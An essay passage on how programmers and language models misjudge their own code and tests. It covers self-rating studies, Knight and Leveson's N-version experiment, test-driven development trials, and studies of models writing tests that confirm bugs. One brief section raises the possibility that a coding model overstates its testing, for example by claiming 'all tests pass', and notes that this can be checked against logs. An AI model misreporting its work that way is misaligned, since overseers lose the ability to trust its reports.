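These students had written tests but never run them, which may have made their results harder to judge. The researchers therefore had the next year's students run their own tests. Of 37 students, 19 still chose the wrong technique, losing an average of 25 points. Each program had six faults this time, so each fault found was worth 17 points. Thirteen of the 19 lost exactly that much, so most of them had confused two techniques that had worked almost equally well for them.

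Students choosing among three techniques at random would be wrong about two times in three, so being wrong half the time is slightly better than guessing, but neither experiment was large enough to rule out guessing. The students were better at naming the program in which they had found the most defects. They also tended to name the technique they thought they had applied best, even though some faults in the second experiment were impossible to find with a particular technique, however carefully a student applied it.

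Vegas and colleagues found no sign that students systematically overrated any one technique when asked which was most effective. But when asked which they liked best, 26 of 38 chose equivalence partitioning, and 17 of those 26 had found more faults with another technique. A team that lets its members use whichever technique they like would probably miss some faults. The students were new to all three techniques, so the experiments can't show whether experienced testers are better at judging which technique works best for them.

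### Rating one's own tests

Salman and Turhan (2018), in *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, asked 87 master's students in Oulu to rate their own performance after a testing task, from 0 (failure) to 100 (perfect). The students came from two successive classes, which had the same task and the same two time limits. The first class appears to be the group of 42 whose tests for the MusicFone application Salman and colleagues later scored for confirmation bias.

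Salman and Turhan compared each student's tests with a list of 68 possible tests. There were four groups of students, one for each combination of class and time limit. The groups covered between 11% and 15% of the list on average, but their average ratings of themselves were between 39 and 47. Students with less time covered significantly less of the list but did not rate themselves significantly lower. Salman and Turhan concluded that testers overestimate their performance.

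The gap between 15% and 47 can't show how much the students overestimated their testing, because the two scales measure different things. The students had never seen the list of 68 tests, and even the best of them covered only 24% of it. A student who wrote nine sensible tests in half an hour could reasonably think their testing was about halfway to perfect.

The correlation between ratings and results avoids this problem, because it depends only on whether better testers rated themselves higher. After adjusting for the time limit and the class, it was −0.28, so students who rated themselves higher tended to have covered slightly less. The relationship is weak, accounting for 8% of the variation, and it wasn't significant without those adjustments. Its meaning also depends on which way students read the scale. Salman and Turhan describe the scale as running from failure to perfect, but NASA's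 standard questionnaire, from which they took it, puts "perfect" at the low end. If any students answered on that version and nobody reversed their scores, the negative correlation would mean that they judged themselves fairly accurately.

### Models judging their own work

Language models may also misjudge their own work, and finding out whether they do requires an independent measure of its quality. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the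 successors to those two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Such scores measure the quality of a model's work, not how well the model judges it. Comparing them with the model's own rating of the same work would show whether the model overrates its work. Using the same scale for both would avoid the problem with Salman and Turhan's comparison.

It should be easier to check whether a coding model overstates how much it has tested than whether a person does. WatchDog lost track of programmers whenever they left the editor, whereas the software that runs a coding model can log every command the model issues. Anyone with the log can check a statement such as "all tests pass" by seeing whether the tests ran and passed, but the log won't show whether the tests' expected answers were right.

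## When the code and its tests share the same misunderstanding

A programmer can test thoroughly, judge that testing accurately and still miss the parcel fault. They may have wanted the code to pass, never thought of trying 20 kg, or misread the carrier's price list. In each case, the tests pass and the customer pays 9 euros instead of 5, but the cause determines the remedy and whether more testing would help.

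### Three reasons for missing the same fault

Suppose the programmer understood the price list but typed < instead of ≤. The release is due that afternoon. They suspect the code around the limit needs another look, but they try 5 kg and 30 kg, see two correct prices and stop testing. This is motivated bias, because wanting the code to pass influenced which tests they chose. If they had tried 20 kg, they would have known at once that 9 euros was wrong.

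A programmer who made the same typing slip might be glad to find it but never think to test 20 kg, which is an oversight. Testing many nearby weights wouldn't help, because 19.999 kg and 20.001 kg both produce the right price. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes this as a common way for faults to survive extensive testing, since the program fails only in a special case and nearby test values don't expose the fault.

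A programmer who misread the price list may conscientiously test 20 kg but will wrongly expect 9 euros. The test passes because the same misreading shaped both the code and the test.

| Cause | What happens at 20 kg | What else it predicts | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the code to pass | Nobody tests it | The same programmer would test a stranger's code harder | New incentives, such as credit for finding faults |
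| Overlooking the case | Nobody tests it | The same programmer would overlook it in a stranger's code too | More varied inputs, including the values at every limit |
| Misreading the specification | The programmer tests it and expects 9 euros | The test would fail on a correct program | A second person's reading of the specification |

The old tests can help a team that finds the fault later work out its cause. If none of them used 20 kg, the programmer either avoided the case or overlooked it. If one did and gave 9 euros as the expected result, a misreading is the likely cause, although the programmer may instead have copied that figure from the program's output.

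A separate tester might help with all three causes, which partly explains the appeal of Glenford Myers's rule that programmers should not test their own programs. But the tester's reading of the price list only helps if it differs from the programmer's. Researchers have to give many people the same task to find out how often separate people make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

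The best-known experiment of this kind tested N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two particular versions will both fail on only one input in a million.

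Engineers were already relying on the idea. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways had a system that turned signals red if its two programs disagreed. Some proponents also wanted to use two versions as pseudo-oracles for each other, to save the work of checking test results.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote the same program. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

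The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions about the specification by email. Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished programs then each had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests in an earlier project. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results. A program failed a run if it crashed or if any of its results differed from the 28th program's.

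The students had written good programs. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. Most versions were more reliable than their authors had estimated. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some coincidences would have happened by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then the probability that no version fails on a given input is

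P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

Let P₁ be the probability that exactly one version fails. The probability that at least two fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. The failure rates in the experiment make P about 0.000126, so independence predicts about 126 coincident failures in a million tests. The real number was ten times as high. To judge whether luck could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

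z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of coincident failures and n the number of tests. This measures how many standard deviations separate the result from the prediction. They needed a z above 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and got 100.51.

Versions from different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and each time a particular Irvine version failed too. That Irvine version failed 936 times in all, so chance would have produced 0.3 joint failures on average. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

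### What the students got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. By their preliminary count, about half involved two or more programs. They described two of these shared faults in detail.

Four students wrongly treated comparing the cosines of angles as equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the programs used numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently.

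The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and measuring that angle. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the affected versions failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, but whenever the second failed, the first did too.

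The researchers had corrected the specification after problems in the earlier project, and they judged that none of the shared faults came from ambiguities or omissions in it. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of shared oversights and gaps in knowledge, but only indirect evidence about misreadings. The difference may not matter much for testing, because a tester who forgets the 180-degree case won't test it, and one who wrongly believes that only 0 degrees counts may test it but expect the wrong answer, so either can miss the fault.

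In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined all the faults and distinguished two ways in which programs failed together. Sometimes the students had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors appeared different but caused failures on the same special inputs.

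The parcel program shows how different errors can produce the same wrong answer. One programmer types < instead of ≤. Another tries to round weights up to the next whole kilogram by dropping the decimals and adding one, which correctly turns 19.5 kg into 20 but also turns exactly 20 kg into 21. The faults are unrelated and in different lines of code, yet both programs charge 9 euros for a 20 kg parcel and the correct price for every other weight. Comparing their outputs would not reveal the error, even though neither programmer misread anything.

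### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the experiment. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed the coincident failures on a "casual programming process" and the use of classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. The average failure rate in one of those experiments was 27%, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that its test inputs might have been unusually difficult. They also noted that a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten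 years' professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment in which six teams followed stricter rules. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran the statistical test on 20 programs from another experiment and also rejected independence.

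Another objection was that 200 acceptance tests were too few. The students had also tested their own programs, and the acceptance tests were only meant to confirm that a program was good enough to include in the experiment. Knight and Leveson cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They thought this made sense because people who write tests are likely to make the same errors that programmers commonly make.

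The reply is convincing on independence but weaker on whether better working methods would reduce the number of shared faults, because nobody had compared methods on the same program. In a later experiment that used the stricter rules, no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions. A group of three versions was on average about 13 times as reliable as one, compared with four times in the NASA experiment. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, credits the rules with an important contribution to this result. The two experiments used different programs and programmers, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

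Bishop also pointed out that the launch program might exaggerate the problem because it combines many conditions with OR. An error in one condition has no effect on the result if another condition is true. Errors in two versions therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, those where the other conditions are false, even if the errors are unrelated. He calculated that this could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred in such a program. The tenfold excess is therefore a poor guide to how often people think alike, and the equivalent errors that the researchers found by reading the code are better evidence.

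In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been among the critics.

### Why independent work doesn't produce independent failures

Programs written by two programmers in complete isolation can still tend to fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why with a short calculation.

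Among everyone who might write a particular program, θ(x) is the share whose version would fail on input x. θ is near zero for an easy input and high for a hard one. If we pick a programmer at random and pick an input according to how often users supply it, the probability that the program fails on that input is E[θ], the average of θ weighted by how often users supply each input.

Next, pick a second programmer without regard to the first. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

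P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of both versions failing, calculated by assuming independent failures. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It can't be negative, so two versions chosen in this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

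Suppose half of all programmers would get the same 1% of inputs wrong, and nobody would get any other input wrong. A single version then fails on a random input with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times as high.

The programmers haven't influenced each other, but a failure of the first program shows that the input was one of the hard ones, on which the second program fails half the time. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) give the example of flight control software, which has a harder task landing in turbulent wind than flying level on a calm day. If one version has just failed, the weather was probably bad, so the other version is more likely to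 fail too.

### An author and a tester who read the same sentence

The same reasoning applies to a programmer and a tester who work from one specification. Suppose the carrier's specification covers 100 cases, one of which is the price at exactly 20 kg. Half of all readers misread that case and nobody misreads the other 99, so readers misread 0.5% of the cases on average. If the programmer misreads a case, it must be the one at 20 kg, and the tester has a 50% chance of misreading it too. A manager who assumed that their misreadings were independent would expect that chance to be only 0.5%.

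How much a tester helps depends on the share of people who misread the sentence. If that share is r, the author writes faulty code with probability r. The probability that both misread the sentence, and the tester therefore confirms the faulty code, is r × r. The figures in the table apply when the author would never notice the misreading alone and the tester tries 20 kg without asking the author what the price should be.

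| Readers who misread the sentence | Fault survives the author's own tests | Fault survives a separate tester |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

A separate tester catches nine in ten of the developer's mistakes when the misreading is unusual, but only one in ten when nearly everyone makes it. Clarifying the specification can reduce faults more than adding a separate tester. If half of all readers misread a sentence, the code would still contain the resulting fault 25% of the time after separate testing. If the carrier rewrote the sentence so that only 10% of readers misread it, that figure would fall to 10% even without a separate tester. Bishop reports that relatively formal notations reduced faults from incomplete and ambiguous specifications.

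The table leaves out one benefit of a separate tester. When the author is right and the tester has misread the price list, the test fails even though the code is correct. If they then reread the price list, they may discover that the sentence is easy to misread. When r is 50%, the two disagree half the time, counting mistakes by either of them.

The parcel program also has only two prices, which makes it unusually likely that two people will agree on a wrong answer. If a program has many possible outputs, two people may misread the same sentence in different ways and expect different answers, so the test will expose the confusion. The Eckhardt and Lee formula still counts two different mistakes as a joint failure, so for such programs it overstates how often a fault would escape a tester.

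Nobody measured r directly in these experiments, but several of the experiments produced misreadings. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote software to protect a nuclear reactor. Every fault the researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. Five of the seven faults were in only one version, and the other two were each in two versions. A second reading would therefore have caught most of the misreadings, though seven faults are too few to estimate a general rate.

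In a rerun of the project, comparing the programs' outputs revealed 31 of 33 faults. The comparisons also exposed a fault shared by versions previously considered perfect. The people who wrote the acceptance test had introduced this fault by getting the test wrong.

Other experiments suggest that misreadings are harder to remove than ordinary mistakes. Bishop reports that in a German project on reactor software, 12 of 104 faults were in the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, ten of them from the specification. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in the NASA experiment with 20 programs, seven of which were similar across versions. Most of the seven were easy to detect, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

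A tester can also differ from the author, or from other testers, in method. Littlewood and colleagues applied the Eckhardt and Lee calculation to people searching for faults, with θ as the probability that a searcher misses a particular fault. Two people who use the same method tend to miss the same faults. For two different methods, A and B, the calculation becomes

P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

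The covariance is negative if the faults that are hard to find by one method tend to be easy to find by the other. The two methods together then do better than they would if they were independent.

They illustrated this with data from students who had learned the principles of railway signalling. One group of 27 checked two programs by reading the code, and another group of 36 tested the same programs by running them. The researchers had seeded each program with eight faults. One of these escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, while another escaped 78% of the readers and only 19% of the testers. From the results for all 16 faults, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what different pairs would miss:

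| Pair | Faults missed, assuming independence | Faults missed, from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 18% | 24% |
| Two testers | 23% | 31% |
| One of each | 21% | 19% |

On these figures, a team that already has a tester would gain more by adding a code reader than a second tester. The figures come from only 16 faults, so the exact percentages could easily differ for other programs. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, noted that it was still an open question which ways of making developers work differently best prevent common failures.

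Changing the verification method helps catch oversights more than misreadings. A code reader who understands the carrier's price list may notice an incorrect < that no tester thought to check. But a code reader who shares the developer's mistaken belief that a 20 kg parcel costs 9 euros will see nothing wrong with the same line.

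## Writing the tests before the code

Bringing in a second person costs money, and a tester who works from the same specification may misread it in the same way as the developer. Writing the tests before the code needs no second person. Writing tests first is the central rule of test-driven development, which *On the Effectiveness of Unit Tests in Test-driven Development* (Tosun, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) traces to NASA's Mercury project in the early 1960s. The programmer Kent Beck made the practice popular about four decades later. Beller and colleagues rarely saw developers follow the rule in their recordings, but researchers have run many trials of whether it helps.

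### The cycle

Each cycle adds one small piece of behaviour. For the parcel program, the first might go like this:

1. The programmer writes a test, which is that a 5 kg parcel costs 5 euros.
2. They run the test and watch it fail, because there is no pricing code yet.
3. They write just enough code to pass it. A function that returns 5 for every weight will do. Then they run all the tests written so far.
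4. They tidy up the code without changing what it does, which programmers call refactoring, and run the tests again.

The next cycle could start with a test that a 30 kg parcel costs 9 euros. The test fails because the function still returns 5, so the programmer adds code that compares the weight with 20.

A programmer who writes the test first can't copy the expected answer from the program's output, because there is none yet. Watching the test fail before writing the code also guards against tests that can never fail. If the programmer forgets the line that compares the price with 5, the test will pass even on an empty function, and the programmer will notice because they expected it to fail. If they had written the code first, they would have expected the test to pass, and it would have. Such tests do occur, and Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First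 Approach to Programming*, had to remove empty and trivially passing tests from their students' work before counting the rest.

But this check does not catch a misreading, because a test with the wrong expected answer also fails at first. The parcel programmer can write a test that expects 9 euros at 20 kg, watch it fail on the function that always returns 5, and then write the faulty comparison that makes it pass. They have followed every step but produced a faulty program with a self-confirming test.

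Writing the test first could still help indirectly. Erdogmus and colleagues argue that it forces programmers to state precisely what the code should do, and someone who must write down the price at exactly 20 kg may go back and reread the price list. This only works if they think of testing 20 kg, and the test-first cycle doesn't specify which inputs to try. The cycle may even encourage positive tests, since each test describes the next thing to build. In the bowling experiment by Čaušević and colleagues, the students who wrote tests first produced 72 positive and 29 negative tests, compared with 74 and 42 for those who wrote tests last.

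### Trials of the code

Erdogmus and colleagues taught third-year students in Turin to work in small steps. They randomly assigned the students, balancing the groups for skill, to write tests either before or after the code for each feature. The students wrote a program to score bowling games. Of the 35 who took part, 24 handed in usable work, including 11 from the test-first group. The researchers then ran each program through 105 tests that the students had never seen.

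The test-first students wrote 52% more tests per hour on average than the test-last students, or 28% more excluding two test-last students who wrote none. The average quality scores of the two groups' programs were within 2% of each other, with the test-last group slightly ahead. The test-first group delivered 28% more features per hour, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Students who wrote more tests per hour also delivered more features per hour, whichever group they were in. Erdogmus and colleagues inferred that writing tests first makes programmers more productive by getting them to write more tests. The correlation is weak evidence for this because both figures are divided by the same number of hours, so a student who worked fast would score high on both.

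Test-driven development also uses smaller steps than ordinary practice. Advocates recommend cycles of about five minutes, and ten at most. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate the effect of small steps from the effect of the order in which tests and code are written. They ran five-day workshops for 39 professional programmers at two companies, asking them to write tests first on some tasks and last on others. A plug-in recorded each cycle, and the researchers used their own tests to score the finished programs from 0 to 100. They collected 82 records, each covering one person's work on one task.

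They began with a statistical model that included the share of cycles in which the programmer had written the test first, then removed whatever contributed least. The order of work dropped out, leaving

quality = 77.7 − 0.34G − 0.43U − 0.25R

where G is the person's median cycle length in minutes, U is how far their cycles typically departed from that length, and R is the percentage of cycles spent on refactoring. Someone whose cycles were ten minutes longer would thus score 3.4 points lower, other things being equal. The negative figure for refactoring is hard to interpret, because the plug-in couldn't distinguish pure tidying from tidying mixed with new, untested code.

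The model explains only 12% of the variation in quality, and it can't show that short cycles cause good code. Fucci and colleagues mention a study by Müller and Höfer in which the length and regularity of cycles best distinguished experts from novices, so short, even cycles may partly be a sign of skill. The data are also a limited test of whether the order of testing and coding matters, because on average only a third of the cycles were test-first, even though many of the programmers were told to work that way.

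However, other studies they describe support their interpretation. Pančur and Ciglarič ran two controlled experiments in which both groups worked in steps of similar size, and found that writing the tests first had no detectable effect on quality or productivity. A meta-analysis by Rafique and Mišić found that test-driven development improved quality slightly compared with leaving all testing until the end. In academic studies that compared it with testing after each small step, it did slightly worse. Test-driven development may well help some teams, but probably because it makes them test often.

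### Trials of the tests

These trials measured whether the finished code was correct. They can't show how often programmers' own tests confirmed their mistakes, because a program can fail the researchers' tests for many reasons. A few experiments have examined the programmers' tests directly.

Čaušević and colleagues ran the students' tests on one another's programs. The tests written first failed 284 times and those written last failed 290 times, but one test-first student's tests accounted for 144 of the 284 failures. The median was 17 failures for a test-first student and 31 for a test-last student. With seven students in each group, these results are little evidence about which approach is better at finding mistakes.

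Two other experiments used seeded faults. Tosun and colleagues studied 24 professionals, many of whom had apparently also taken part in the study by Fucci and colleagues. For the ten who produced usable tests under both methods, the tests caught an average of 83.5% of the seeded faults when written first and 57.5% when written last. However, everyone wrote tests last on one task and then first on a different one, so the task or the extra practice could explain the gap.

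Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Retainment of Test-driven Development*, followed 30 students in Bari through four sessions over about six months. The students worked however they liked in the first and third sessions and used test-driven development in the second and fourth. Test-driven development made no difference to the quality of their code, but their tests caught an average of 40% of seeded faults when they used it, compared with 32% when they worked in their own way. The whole gain came from the last session, where the average was 49%, compared with 32% in each of the other three, so practice may again be part of the explanation.

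Seeded faults are also a poor way to detect self-confirming tests. A tool makes many copies of the author's program, changes one small thing in each, and counts the copies on which a test fails. The tests must first pass on the original program, whether or not that program is correct. If the parcel programmer wrote < by mistake, the tool might replace it with ≤, which corrects the program. A test that wrongly expects 9 euros at 20 kg will then fail on the corrected copy, and the tool will count this as a fault caught.

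Čaušević and colleagues came closest to a direct count. They found seven tests with wrong expected answers, two written by test-first students and five by test-last students, and excluded them from their analysis. They didn't report whether these tests passed on the programs of the students who wrote them, and the numbers are too small to show that writing tests first helped.

### When a model has seen its own faulty program

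A language model's output depends on the text already in its context, including anything it wrote earlier in the conversation, so a faulty program there can affect the tests it writes. *Large Language Models for Software Testing*, a 2025 research roadmap, examined 20 ways of using language models to generate test oracles and found that 75% included the program under test in the prompt. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reported that a model was worse at recognising correct expected answers when the code it was given was faulty. In one case, it rejected a correct value because the code returned −2.

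Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters when the same model writes both the program and the tests. They used five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the "mini" versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and three collections of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). Each model wrote ten programs for every task. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, unless they failed more than half of the collection's own tests. For each task, they then chose the remaining program that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were hard to expose.

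They then asked the model for tests in two ways. In one, the conversation contained the task description and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply. In the other, a new conversation contained only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

The fault detection rate was about 14% when the model had the faulty program in its context and about 25% when it didn't. All five models did better without the program, by between 8 and 18 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the researchers put the code directly into the prompt and found that adding the description hardly helped. Models did poorly with or without it, and the average difference was 1.9 points.

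Prompts that encouraged reasoning didn't solve the problem. The researchers asked the models to summarise the code first, to think step by step, or to check their tests by answering questions about them. When the models could see the code, average fault detection with each of these methods was 13 to 16 points lower than when they simply wrote tests from the description. Two of the five models reasoned by default, and they had much the same problem as the others.

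Claude Haiku 4.5 detected more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when asked to check its work. The tests written from the description didn't run more of the code, and they often did worse at trying inputs on which the faulty program went wrong. So their advantage probably lay in the expected answers, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check those directly. In the parcel example, a model that has seen the code may be quite likely to test 20 kg, but also likely to give 9 euros as the correct price.

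When the researchers made the MBPP task descriptions deliberately vague, tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults on average than tests written from a clear description together with the code.

### Tests from buggy code and from fixed code

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same problem in code that people had written. They took 318 functions with real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects, along with the developers' fixed versions. Eleven models wrote tests from each version, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

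| Share of tests that | Written from buggy code | Written from fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only on the buggy version | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Pass only on the fixed version | 2.98% | 8.51% |

All the percentages are small because most tests check behaviour the bug doesn't affect. Still, models that saw buggy code wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct than tests that exposed it. The results for fixed code aren't a realistic target, since a model can take the right answers from that code, as it takes wrong ones from buggy code, and nobody has the fixed version before finding the bug.

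This may be why more capable models aren't safer. Reasoning models wrote more tests that passed only on the buggy version (4.6%, against 2.9% for the others), but they also wrote more useful tests when given the fixed code. They seem to have been better at working out what the code did, which is a disadvantage when the code is wrong.

To see the effect inside the models, Zhao and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to write a given test T after reading code C:

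S(T, C) = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the pieces of text, called tokens, that make up the test. S is the average log probability of a token, so a higher score means a more likely test. For the model DeepSeek-V3, tests that treated the bug as correct scored −1.21 on average after the buggy code and −1.31 after the fixed code. Over a test of 100 tokens, that difference of 0.1 per token makes the test about 22,000 times as likely after the buggy code as after the fixed code.

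Removing the code helped when a written description replaced it. Zhao and colleagues had the models describe what each function was meant to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the share that treated the bug as correct fell from 3.84% to 2.69%. When the buggy code stayed in the prompt with the description, the shares were 3.17% and 3.80%, hardly better than with the code alone.

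They got the best results by asking the models to look for mistakes in the code before describing it, which raised the share of tests that exposed the bug to 4.98%. The share was only 3.06% when the models got the same instruction but could still see the code while writing the tests. But a description based on buggy code can repeat the bug. Two people read the descriptions written by two of the models and found that 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's still included it.

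A team that judges generated tests by the usual measures may not notice any of this. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that developers of test generators typically check whether the tests pass and how much of the changed code the tests run. A test with the wrong expected answer can do well on both measures.

### Why order seems to matter more for models

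The trials with people found little or no benefit from writing tests first, while Konstantinou and colleagues found a large one, partly because the studies measured different things. Most of the human trials scored finished programs, many of which were largely correct, and programmers could also find mistakes by looking at the output. Konstantinou and colleagues scored only the tests, and only on programs they knew to be faulty. None of the human trials compared tests this way, so people who write tests after faulty code may also do worse than the trials suggest.

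The two kinds of study also separated the tests from the code to different degrees. A person doing test-driven development has seen the code from earlier cycles when writing the next test, and probably has a plan for the code that will pass it. Konstantinou and colleagues call their better-performing condition a "Test-Driven Workflow", but the models in it saw no code, which is closer to giving the description to a verifier with a fresh context. A model that worked through the full cycle in one conversation would have its own code in its context by the second test, and might lose much of the advantage. Nobody wrote a program to pass the models' tests, so the experiment also doesn't show that models write better programs when they write the tests first.

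Even without the code, the models missed about three quarters of the faults. This figure would probably be lower for ordinary faults and larger models, since the researchers had picked faults that were hard to expose and most of the models were their developers' smaller versions. But the tests also came from the same model and description as the faulty program. Even in a new conversation, without the program in its context, a model that misread "up to 20" when writing the code may misread it again when writing the test.

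## The rule against testing one's own program and the growth of test teams

When developers write tests first, the same person is still responsible for the code and its tests. Under an older rule, somebody else does the testing. This rule developed in two books from the 1970s, one by Gerald Weinberg and the other by Glenford Myers. Both thought programmers judge their own code poorly, but they recommended different remedies.

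### Weinberg on programmers and their egos

Weinberg's 1971 book *The Psychology of Computer Programming* uses the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why programmers overlook errors in their own programs. According to Festinger, people dislike holding conflicting beliefs and relieve the discomfort by changing or reinterpreting one of them. Programmers who see a program as an extension of themselves, and who think they are good at their job, face such a conflict whenever the program looks wrong, and the easiest way to avoid it is not to notice the error. Weinberg thought that people have an almost unlimited ability to overlook what they would rather not see. In a passage quoted in the computer scientist Alex Groce's review of the book, Weinberg adds that such programmers try to prove the program correct, even if that means overlooking errors that would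 look monstrous to anyone else.

In a later essay, Weinberg described programmers who take any question about their code as an attack on their worth as human beings. That reaction keeps colleagues from finding the bugs too.

Weinberg's remedy was "egoless programming", in which programmers treat code as the team's property and regularly read one another's work. They still look for errors in their own programs. In a comment on the book's *Silver Anniversary Edition*, Johanna Rothman says that everyone tries to find defects and expects to have made some. Weinberg's example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who kept telling people what a lousy programmer he was and pressed them to read his programs for errors.

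Weinberg also proposed a way to curb overconfidence, which appears among Goodreads' *The Psychology of Computer Programming Quotes*. A system would plant random errors in a program and keep a record of their locations hidden from the programmer. A programmer who found only six of ten planted errors would have reason to think that about 40% of the real ones remained. That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. It would be too low for misreadings, because the programmer who made them can't recognise them as errors.

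### Myers's two reasons and one exception

Myers turned the observation into a rule in his 1979 textbook. In the section *The Psychology of Testing*, he defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors" and rejects the idea that it means showing that the program works. He thinks the definition matters because people are goal-oriented, and those who set out to show that a program has no errors will subconsciously favour tests that it passes.

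*Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of University of Auckland lecture slides, goes through the principles in Myers's book. The second is that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. Myers argues that most programmers can't switch from building a program to trying to expose its errors, and that a programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests.

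The first reason resembles Weinberg's, but the second doesn't involve ego. Weinberg's remedy could help with misreadings too, if the colleague who reads the code also reads the specification.

Myers compares programmers to writers, who shouldn't proofread their own work. The Auckland lecturer points out that good writers revise several times before showing anyone a draft, and asks whether programmers should at least write the first tests based on the structure of their code.

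Myers makes an exception for debugging, which he thinks the original programmer does more efficiently. A tester can discover that a 20 kg parcel costs too much, but the person who wrote the comparison will probably find the mistake faster. Weinberg had also separated the two tasks, but by the temperament each requires. He thought that detecting errors takes a conniving mind that enjoys uncovering flaws, while locating them takes persistence and the collecting instincts of a pack rat. Under Myers's division of labour, the tester has to report every failure to the programmer, who then has to send back the corrected code.

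Myers's third principle extends the rule to organisations, which he thought had psychological problems much like those of individual programmers. Managers answer for schedules and budgets, and thorough testing can look like a threat to both. Myers accepted that organisations find some of their own errors but considered it more economical to have an objective, independent party do the testing. The Auckland lecturer doubts that outsiders will know what the customer wants, and asks whether the principle suits only programs with good specifications. If the carrier's price list doesn't mention parcels that weigh nothing, an outside tester has to ask somebody whether charging 5 euros for one is an error.

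### How test departments grew

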